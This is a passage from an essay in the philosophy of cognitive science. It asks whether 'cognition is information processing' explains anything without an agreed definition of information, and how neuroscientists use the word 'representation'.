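Brette widened his criticism in his 2026 book *The Brain, In Theory*. He argues that computation, coding, control and optimisation are all engineers' concepts, and that neuroscientists who use them treat the brain's biology as an implementation detail. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, covered the book favourably, publishing an extract and a long interview. The title of the interview, Middlebrooks' *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts* (2026), implies that he is right on the main point. The 2019 commentaries, which mix support and criticism, are a better test of how well his arguments stand up to specialists.

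Brette's *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* argues that the brain is not literally a computer because nobody can program it. A programmable machine has a part that a user can set however she likes to make the machine do what she wants. In the brain, the obvious candidates for this part are the synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strengths affect what the network does. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a network of simple artificial neurons can carry out any logical function if somebody chooses the right connections. Brette replies that the same is true of a heap of transistors if somebody wires them up properly, but that a heap of transistors is not a computer.

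He then argues that evolution doesn't do the choosing in a brain, because genes specify proteins and not the strength of each synapse, and because natural selection has no goal. He argues that the brain doesn't program itself either. Learning changes synapses only in the ways that biological processes allow, so a cat, for example, can't set its own synapses to play chess.

This is a good argument against calling the brain a programmable computer. It counts against calling the brain a computer at all only if all computers must be programmable, and a simple pocket calculator computes although its owner can't program it. Brette acknowledges that the debate is usually about whether the brain computes, not whether it is a computer. He quotes David Marr, a pioneer of computational neuroscience, who thought calling the brain a computer without qualification was "misleading" and preferred to call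 it an information-processing device.

Information processing requires even less than computation in Turing's sense. A fire alarm and H1 can both process information without being programmable to do anything else. Brette wants neuroscientists to see the brain as a developing community of living cells rather than as an engineer's assembly of components. But living cells can signal to one another, as bacteria do when they settle together on a surface. His view is an alternative to the idea that somebody designed the brain's signals or that something inside the brain reads them, but it is compatible with signals that cells have evolved to use.

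## Whether the thesis explains without an agreed definition

Critics of the metaphor argue about what the word "information" suggests. A blunter objection is that nobody can judge the information-processing thesis, as metaphor or as fact, until somebody settles what information is. Diamant (2014), in *Cognitive image processing*, reports that Google gave 19,000 results for the exact words "cognition is information processing". He complains that although people use "information" everywhere, "no one actually knows what it means". The complaint can be turned into an argument:

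1. A statement explains something only if its terms have determinate meanings.
2. "Information" has no agreed meaning in cognitive science.
3. So "cognition is information processing" explains nothing.

The second premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Cognitive scientists can use "information" precisely in particular explanations without sharing a single meaning of the word. Hyman, for example, used it to mean entropy when he predicted how fast people would respond to lights. Two psychologists who otherwise disagreed about information would still calculate the same 2.4 bits for the same set of lights. The argument is therefore a bigger problem for the general claim that cognition is information processing than for theories like Hyman's.

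### Genes and temperature

The first premise is also too strong, because scientists often explain things with terms they can't yet define, as Palmer and Kimchi's comparison with Mendel suggested. When Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, he deliberately left open what genes were. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant worked out the order of several genes on a fruit fly chromosome without needing to know what genes are made of. He used how often flies inherited the genes separately, which was about 1% of the time for yellow bodies and white eyes, and about 30% for white eyes and vermilion eyes. If the three genes lay in a line in that order, flies should inherit yellow and vermilion separately about 31% of the time, and Sturtevant found about 32%.

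Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, suggest that lacking a definition can even help scientists explore something new, citing genes and viruses as examples. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, says that neuroscientists have no clear and widely accepted account of "representation" either, and that this has not hindered their research.

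Temperature is a similar case. People used thermometers from the seventeenth century onwards without knowing what they were measuring. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at two fixed points could disagree in between, because the two liquids expand unevenly. Scientists concluded that at least one of the instruments was wrong and looked for better ones. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on any particular substance.

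The meanings of "information" are not converging in this way. The watcher who misreads the lanterns every night still gets one full bit from them, but that bit is not a faulty measurement of his false belief about the troops. Shannon information and content are different things, so better instruments would not make them converge.

A closer comparison is with "heat", which people once used both for how hot a thing is and for how much heat it takes in. In the 1760s Joseph Black showed that melting ice takes in a great deal of heat without getting warmer, so people had to distinguish the two. Piccinini and Scarantino similarly distinguish three senses of "information", using the example "I have a toothache", although most cognitive scientists still use one word for all three.

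Biologists never fully agreed on a definition of "gene" either. They use the word for a stretch of DNA, and also for an inherited difference that affects a trait. They can still use it productively because the method usually makes clear which meaning they intend.

Another suggestion is that "information" needs no explicit definition because theories define it through the role it plays in them. Wright (2009) attributes this view to the philosopher Aaron Sloman in a mailing-list message and compares information with energy. But physicists had good reason to treat motion, heat and electricity as forms of energy, because a given amount of one always yields the same amount of another. Bits and contents have no such fixed conversion, so if theories define "information" by its role, they seem to define several concepts.

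### One new definition

Some writers think the remedy is a single definition that covers every use. Deacon (2007) argues that a scientific account of signs and meaning needs a theory of information that unites the term's physical, biological, cognitive and computational uses, and says that no such theory exists. *Control Information Theory* proposes a candidate, which defines information as the capacity to control matter and energy in purposive processes and measures it by the energy that a unit of information can control. This definition connects information with what it is for, but it seems to imply that the same thermostat signal contains more information when the thermostat is connected to a larger boiler.

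Diamant, who worked on computer vision, defines information as "a linguistic description of structures observable in a given data set", a definition he dates to 2005. His main example is a digital image. Neighbouring pixels of similar colour or brightness form clusters, and a description of these clusters is physical information. An observer may then group the clusters into something meaningful, and a description of that is semantic information. "Two dots, a comma, a circle" describes a drawing physically, and "a human face" describes it semantically. Physical information can be expressed in any language, including mathematics, but semantic information requires a natural human language. Diamant thinks people settle the semantic groupings by convention, so nobody can derive them from the pixels.

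The distinction between describing marks and saying what they depict is sensible, but the definition is a poor basis for explaining cognition. A description needs someone to give it, and "observable" implies an observer, so the definition takes for granted the abilities that cognitive scientists want to explain.

Diamant's account of information also conflicts with his view that every living being has cognition. In *Designing Artificial Cognitive Architectures*, Diamant (2018) defines cognition as the ability to process information. He identifies cognitive information with semantic information, which on his account requires human language. Bacteria have no human language, so by his definitions they should have no cognition. He says that nobody yet knows how different living things process semantic information, but discoveries about bacteria would not remove the conflict, because it lies in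 the definitions.

Diamant admitted in 2014 that he knew what semantic information was but not what it meant to process it, which leaves half of the thesis unexplained. By 2018 he held that memories are texts written in strings of nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. His evidence was an experiment in which researchers used RNA from trained sea snails to transfer a learned response to untrained ones. The experiment suggests that RNA can change how a snail reacts, but it does not show that the RNA describes anything, as a text would.

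Diamant also inferred that machine learning was unsound, because semantic information "cannot be learned". But programs trained on labelled photographs now routinely name the objects in new ones. He could reply that people supplied the labels, but children also learn what things are called from other people.

A new definition also would not change what earlier studies investigated. Hick measured entropy, Gibson looked for patterns in light, and memory researchers studied false beliefs, so even if they all adopted Diamant's definition, none of their results would be about information in that sense. Engineers accepted Shannon's definition because they could prove and build things with it, and a rival would have to be as useful to psychologists.

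### Several theses under one name

Pluralists give up the search for one definition. They treat "cognition is information processing" as several claims, each of which may be true or false independently of the others. For example, a person could accept that all cognition exploits correlations with the surroundings and still agree with Hutto and Myin that nothing in a frog is true or false.

A pluralist can go further and replace the word "information" whenever it causes trouble. Manzotti asks whether anyone needs the noun at all. He compares calling a printed letter a piece of information with calling a slip on a banana peel a piece of bad luck, which nobody would look for in the peel. The sentence "H1 carries information about movement" can become "H1 fires more when the scene moves inwards, and the fly uses this to steer", which makes the same predictions. If a writer can't find such a replacement,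 there is probably a gap in the explanation that the word made hard to see.

Without an agreed definition, the thesis loses its unity. Part of its appeal was that one idea seemed to connect telephone lines, nerve cells and memories. If a nerve cell has information in the sense of bits and a memory has it in the sense of content, a discovery about one is not automatically evidence about the other. Someone has to connect the two senses, as Rathkopf did for the bit rates of single neurons. *Information in Explaining Cognition* similarly says that research programmes have to use a shared concept of information consistently if they are to unite around it, but that knowing where their concepts differ is still useful if they are only loosely coordinated.

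### Letting each theory set the sense

*Information in Explaining Cognition*, by the philosopher Nir Fresco, works out a third answer, in which the theory comes first. A scientist starts with a theory of some part of cognition, finds out what that theory requires of information, and then looks for an account of information that fits. Fresco adapts two questions that the philosopher William Ramsey had asked about representation:

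- Does describing the process in terms of information improve the explanation?
- Do the underlying states really play the role that the description gives them, and if so, how?

Hick's work on reaction times shows why an explanation needs both a description in bits and a claim about what happens in the person. Describing his signal lamps in bits improved the explanation, since it led to Hyman's predictions. But something in the person also had to take longer for each extra bit, and after enough practice it no longer did.

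Fresco replaces the division between natural and non-natural information with three categories, partly because it is unclear whether non-natural information and representation are the same thing. Natural information is still a correlation in the world. Sensory information is what the sense organs supply. It differs from natural information because receptors do more than mirror their surroundings. For instance, smell receptors respond less after long exposure to smoke, even though the fire is still burning.

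Endogenous information comes from within and reflects expectations, memories and goals. When two lights flash one after the other, people may see a single light move between them, and neurons in the primary visual cortex fire along the path where nothing moved. Hallucinations are a more extreme case, and some researchers explain them as expectations outweighing the senses. According to Fresco, only sensory and endogenous information can be false.

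He then lists six requirements that theories of cognition often place on information. A theory need not impose all six, and he expects the list to change as the science does. He tests the list on the global workspace theory of consciousness. According to this theory, specialised areas of the brain process sights, sounds, memories and plans unconsciously and compete for access to a widespread network of neurons, the workspace. When activity passes a threshold, the network "ignites" and broadcasts the winning item to the rest of the brain. Being conscious of the item, according to the theory, is this broadcasting, which lets the person remember the item, talk about it and act on it.

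| Requirement | Example | Does the global workspace theory make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists can measure information | An ant that directs others through a maze of left and right turns has to convey one bit per turn | Partly, since most of the measurements are indirect |
| It is not tied to one physical medium | A shout of "Fire!" passes from the air to the eardrum to the auditory nerve | Yes, since sights, sounds and memories all enter the same workspace |
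| It does not need a sender | Dark clouds are a sign of rain, but nobody sent them | Only trivially, since some input comes from lifeless things |
| It depends on a receiver | Smoke does not inform an animal that can neither see nor smell it | Yes, since the workspace and the specialised areas receive from each other |
| Some of it is symbolic and some is not | A sentence is symbolic, and the felt position of an arm is not | Yes, since experimenters test the theory with both words and striped patterns |
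| It can be mistaken | A young vervet monkey gives the eagle alarm for a bird that isn't an eagle | Yes, since noise or faulty selection can lead to the broadcast of something false |

Information's role in measurement is more doubtful. One study of brain waves used a form of mutual information as an index of consciousness, but researchers more often look for synchrony, in which distant brain areas become active in step. Fresco concedes that information may play a smaller role in the theory than it appears to, if that role depends on measuring information directly.

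A theory can meet the requirements and still be false. It can also meet them without needing the concept of information, because a theorist may use the word in all six ways out of habit. A better check is to remove the word and see whether the theory explains less. One could say only that activity in one area spreads to many others and changes what they do. This would omit the claim that what spreads to the areas for speech, memory and action depends on the same thing, such as which word was on the screen. Without that claim, the theory could not explain why a person who sees "lemon" says "lemon" and later remembers it, so "information" contributes something to the explanation here.

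Fresco's approach answers the argument from missing definition well, because it requires "information" to have a determinate meaning within each theory, not across the whole field. But a single theory may need more than one sense. Shannon's measure quantifies information but can't account for error, since a number of bits can't be true or false. Accounts based on function allow for error but have no agreed way of measuring content. A supporter of global workspace theory who measures mutual information and then explains a hallucination in terms of information is therefore using the word in two senses.

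### From a correlation to a representation

Changing the meaning of a word in the middle of an argument is equivocation, and it is the main danger of leaving "information" unsettled. Suppose an experimenter shows a person apples, half of them ripe, and finds a neuron that fires only for the ripe ones. The following reasoning sounds natural:

1. The neuron's activity correlates with ripeness.
2. So it carries information about ripeness.
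3. So the brain has information about ripeness.
4. So the brain represents the apples as ripe.

If "information" means natural information, the second line only repeats the first, so moving from one to the other is harmless. The third line suggests that the brain can use the correlation, which nobody has tested. The fourth introduces a state that could be false. The word "information" makes each line look like a small step from the one before, but by the fourth the experimenter has claimed far more than she found.

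The apples come from Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, a paper that *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* published in 2026. They separate four kinds of evidence that neuroscientists offer for a representation. Three of these have formulas, in which s is the feature of interest (ripeness), r is the response of the neuron, and n is some other feature (colour):

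sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes. Specificity, called coding efficiency in the studies of H1, is the share of the variation in the response that ripeness accounts for. Invariance is 1 if colour makes no difference to the response once ripeness is fixed.

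If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one green, the neuron's sensitivity to ripeness is at its maximum of 1. Suppose the experimenter then switches to a variety in which half of the ripe apples and half of the unripe ones are red. If the neuron was responding to colour all along, its sensitivity to ripeness is now 0, and so is its invariance to colour. The first experiment measured the correlation correctly but could not show which feature the neuron tracked, because ripeness and colour always occurred together.

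The fourth kind of evidence, which Pohl and colleagues call functionality, is that the brain uses the response. A neuron might track an apple's ripeness, regardless of its colour, only because it picks up stray activity from the area that guides the decision to eat the apple. Correlations can't exclude this, as with the mice that judged tones, so experimenters have to intervene.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, divide the steps from a correlation to its use more finely by asking whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for some task, whether it is in a format the next stage can read, and whether anything does read it. For example, the signals leaving the eye carry information the animal needs about which object is in view, but the brain has to rework their format over several stages before a simple mechanism can extract it.

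Showing that a system uses information is not enough to show that it misrepresents something. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip her view and then reaches to the left for an object on the right. She has lost no information in Shannon's sense. To say that she misrepresents the object's position, one needs an account of what her visual states are supposed to indicate or what they lead her to do.

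### What researchers mean by "representation"

Whether scientists make this slide depends on what they take the words to mean, and there is better evidence about "representation" than about "information". Favela and Machery's survey described experiments on the brain's response to pictures of faces. They analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, who rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the brain activity responded to the faces, processed them, carried information about them, was about them, identified them or represented them.

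Nearly all of them also said that cognition involves representations. But when asked about a particular neural response, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented a face. Their answers clustered in the middle rather than splitting between agreement and disagreement. These researchers were more willing to say that the activity responded to faces, processed them or carried information about them.

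Favela and Machery varied the details to see what mattered.

| What they varied | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area responded | Little or none |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists were more willing if it was only faces; the effect for neuroscientists was too small to be reliable |
| The area was part of a larger network for recognising faces, or the description did not mention one | None found |

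In a final scenario, a brain area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree that the area had misrepresented the house. Most philosophers think that anything that can represent can also misrepresent, so Favela and Machery concluded that the scientists' concept may not distinguish a representation from a natural sign such as smoke.

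In the survey, "carries information" also drew answers closer to those for "responds" than to those for "represents", which suggests that these scientists mostly hear it as a claim about causes or correlations. If so, they understand the second line of the reasoning about apples correctly, and the problem arises when a reader takes it to mean more. *Commentary on Favela and Machery* considers the bleaker possibility that scientists understand even "about" in the way that smoke is about fire. It suggests that talk of representation would then be a distraction and neuroscientists should drop it.

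These results should be treated with caution. The researchers sent out 14,338 invitations and also advertised online, and 736 people finished the survey, so the participants may not be typical. Noncommittal answers may also have been right. A response to faces is some evidence for a representation of faces, but the descriptions said little about what the brain did with that response. Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title as the survey, objects that Favela and Machery implausibly assume "representation" has a legitimate role only if scientists can use it to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. But scientists can use a concept to guide research even if it doesn't sort cases cleanly, as Sturtevant did with "gene".

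Pohl and colleagues are more optimistic and think that neuroscientists already agree implicitly on what matters. One of their examples is the parietal cortex, where neurons respond to how many things a person or monkey sees. Some studies found that these responses also depend on how large the things are. Researchers disagree about whether the area represents number or a mixture of number and size, but they all accept that the effect of size is relevant. This agreement is valuable, but it is about evidence, and two researchers can accept the same tests and still mean different things by "representation." Pohl and colleagues say they are not trying to settle what a representation is.

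Baker and colleagues doubt that a single definition would help. They describe three levels at which researchers use the word: for states that carry information, states that the system could use, and states that it does use. They think each level suits different questions. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. The answers varied widely. Some people thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but equivocation is likely when people think and publish at different levels. A researcher may believe that the brain uses a signal but publish evidence only that the signal is there, and readers who share her belief may not notice the difference.

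Researchers also disagree about how to handle the vagueness. In *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, Favela and Machery (2024) doubt that anyone can reform the concept, because scientists pay little attention to philosophers' work on it. They also doubt that anyone can get rid of it, because it is so widespread. They later suggested that imprecision might be worth encouraging, since a loose word helps fields that use it differently to compare their work. The neuroscientist John Krakauer called this "a sad fate" for such an important concept. A loose word may well help people from different fields to start talking, but it doesn't help the experimenter with the apples, who needs to know whether her result is about colour, ripeness or what the person will eat.

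### Thermostats, plants and calculators

If "information processing" applied to everything, the thesis would explain nothing specific about cognition, and the term does apply to many things. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the heater. A plant's shoot bends towards a window because a growth hormone collects on its shaded side. Whether these count as information processing depends on which sense of "information" is used.

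| "Information" means | Thermostat | Plant | Pocket calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the keys that someone presses |
| A correlation that some mechanism has the function of exploiting | Yes, if a designer's purpose gives it a function | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Content that can be false | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, but perhaps only because people interpret it |

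No row covers only the things people ordinarily call minds. Some writers welcome this. *Discussion on the Relationship between Computation, Information, Cognition, and Their Embodiment* presents an approach that treats cognition as a process in all living things, and Diamant agrees, but neither gives a reason to include the thermostat. Baker and colleagues accept that a system could have representations at all three of their levels without having a mind. A definition of cognition therefore needs a further condition, such as Barbara Webb's requirement that the animal use a model of the world.

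The thesis could still explain cognition without defining it. Chemistry explains digestion even though rusting is also a chemical process. The explanation is in the particular reactions, and the general statement that digestion is a chemical process mainly helps people know what kind of explanation to look for. "Cognition is information processing" can guide psychologists in the same way, towards signals and the mechanisms that use them. Strict behaviourists rejected explanations of that kind, so even the general statement excludes some views.

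The thesis excludes more when someone applies it to a particular ability, because not everything that affects behaviour does so as information. Alcohol slows a driver's reactions, but not by giving her brain information about the road. Baker and colleagues make a similar contrast with a frog. A stroke might change how it catches prey, and so might stimulating just the neurons that normally fire when a worm is in view. Only the stimulated frog would behave as if there were a worm in front of it. We can't explain its snap without mentioning what those neurons normally respond to, whereas we can explain the effects of the stroke by describing only the damage.

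An informational explanation of an ability can therefore be wrong. If an experimenter scrambled the link between H1's spikes and the movement of the scene without changing the number of spikes, and the fly still steered just as well, then H1's information about movement would not explain the steering, however many bits per second the cell transmitted.
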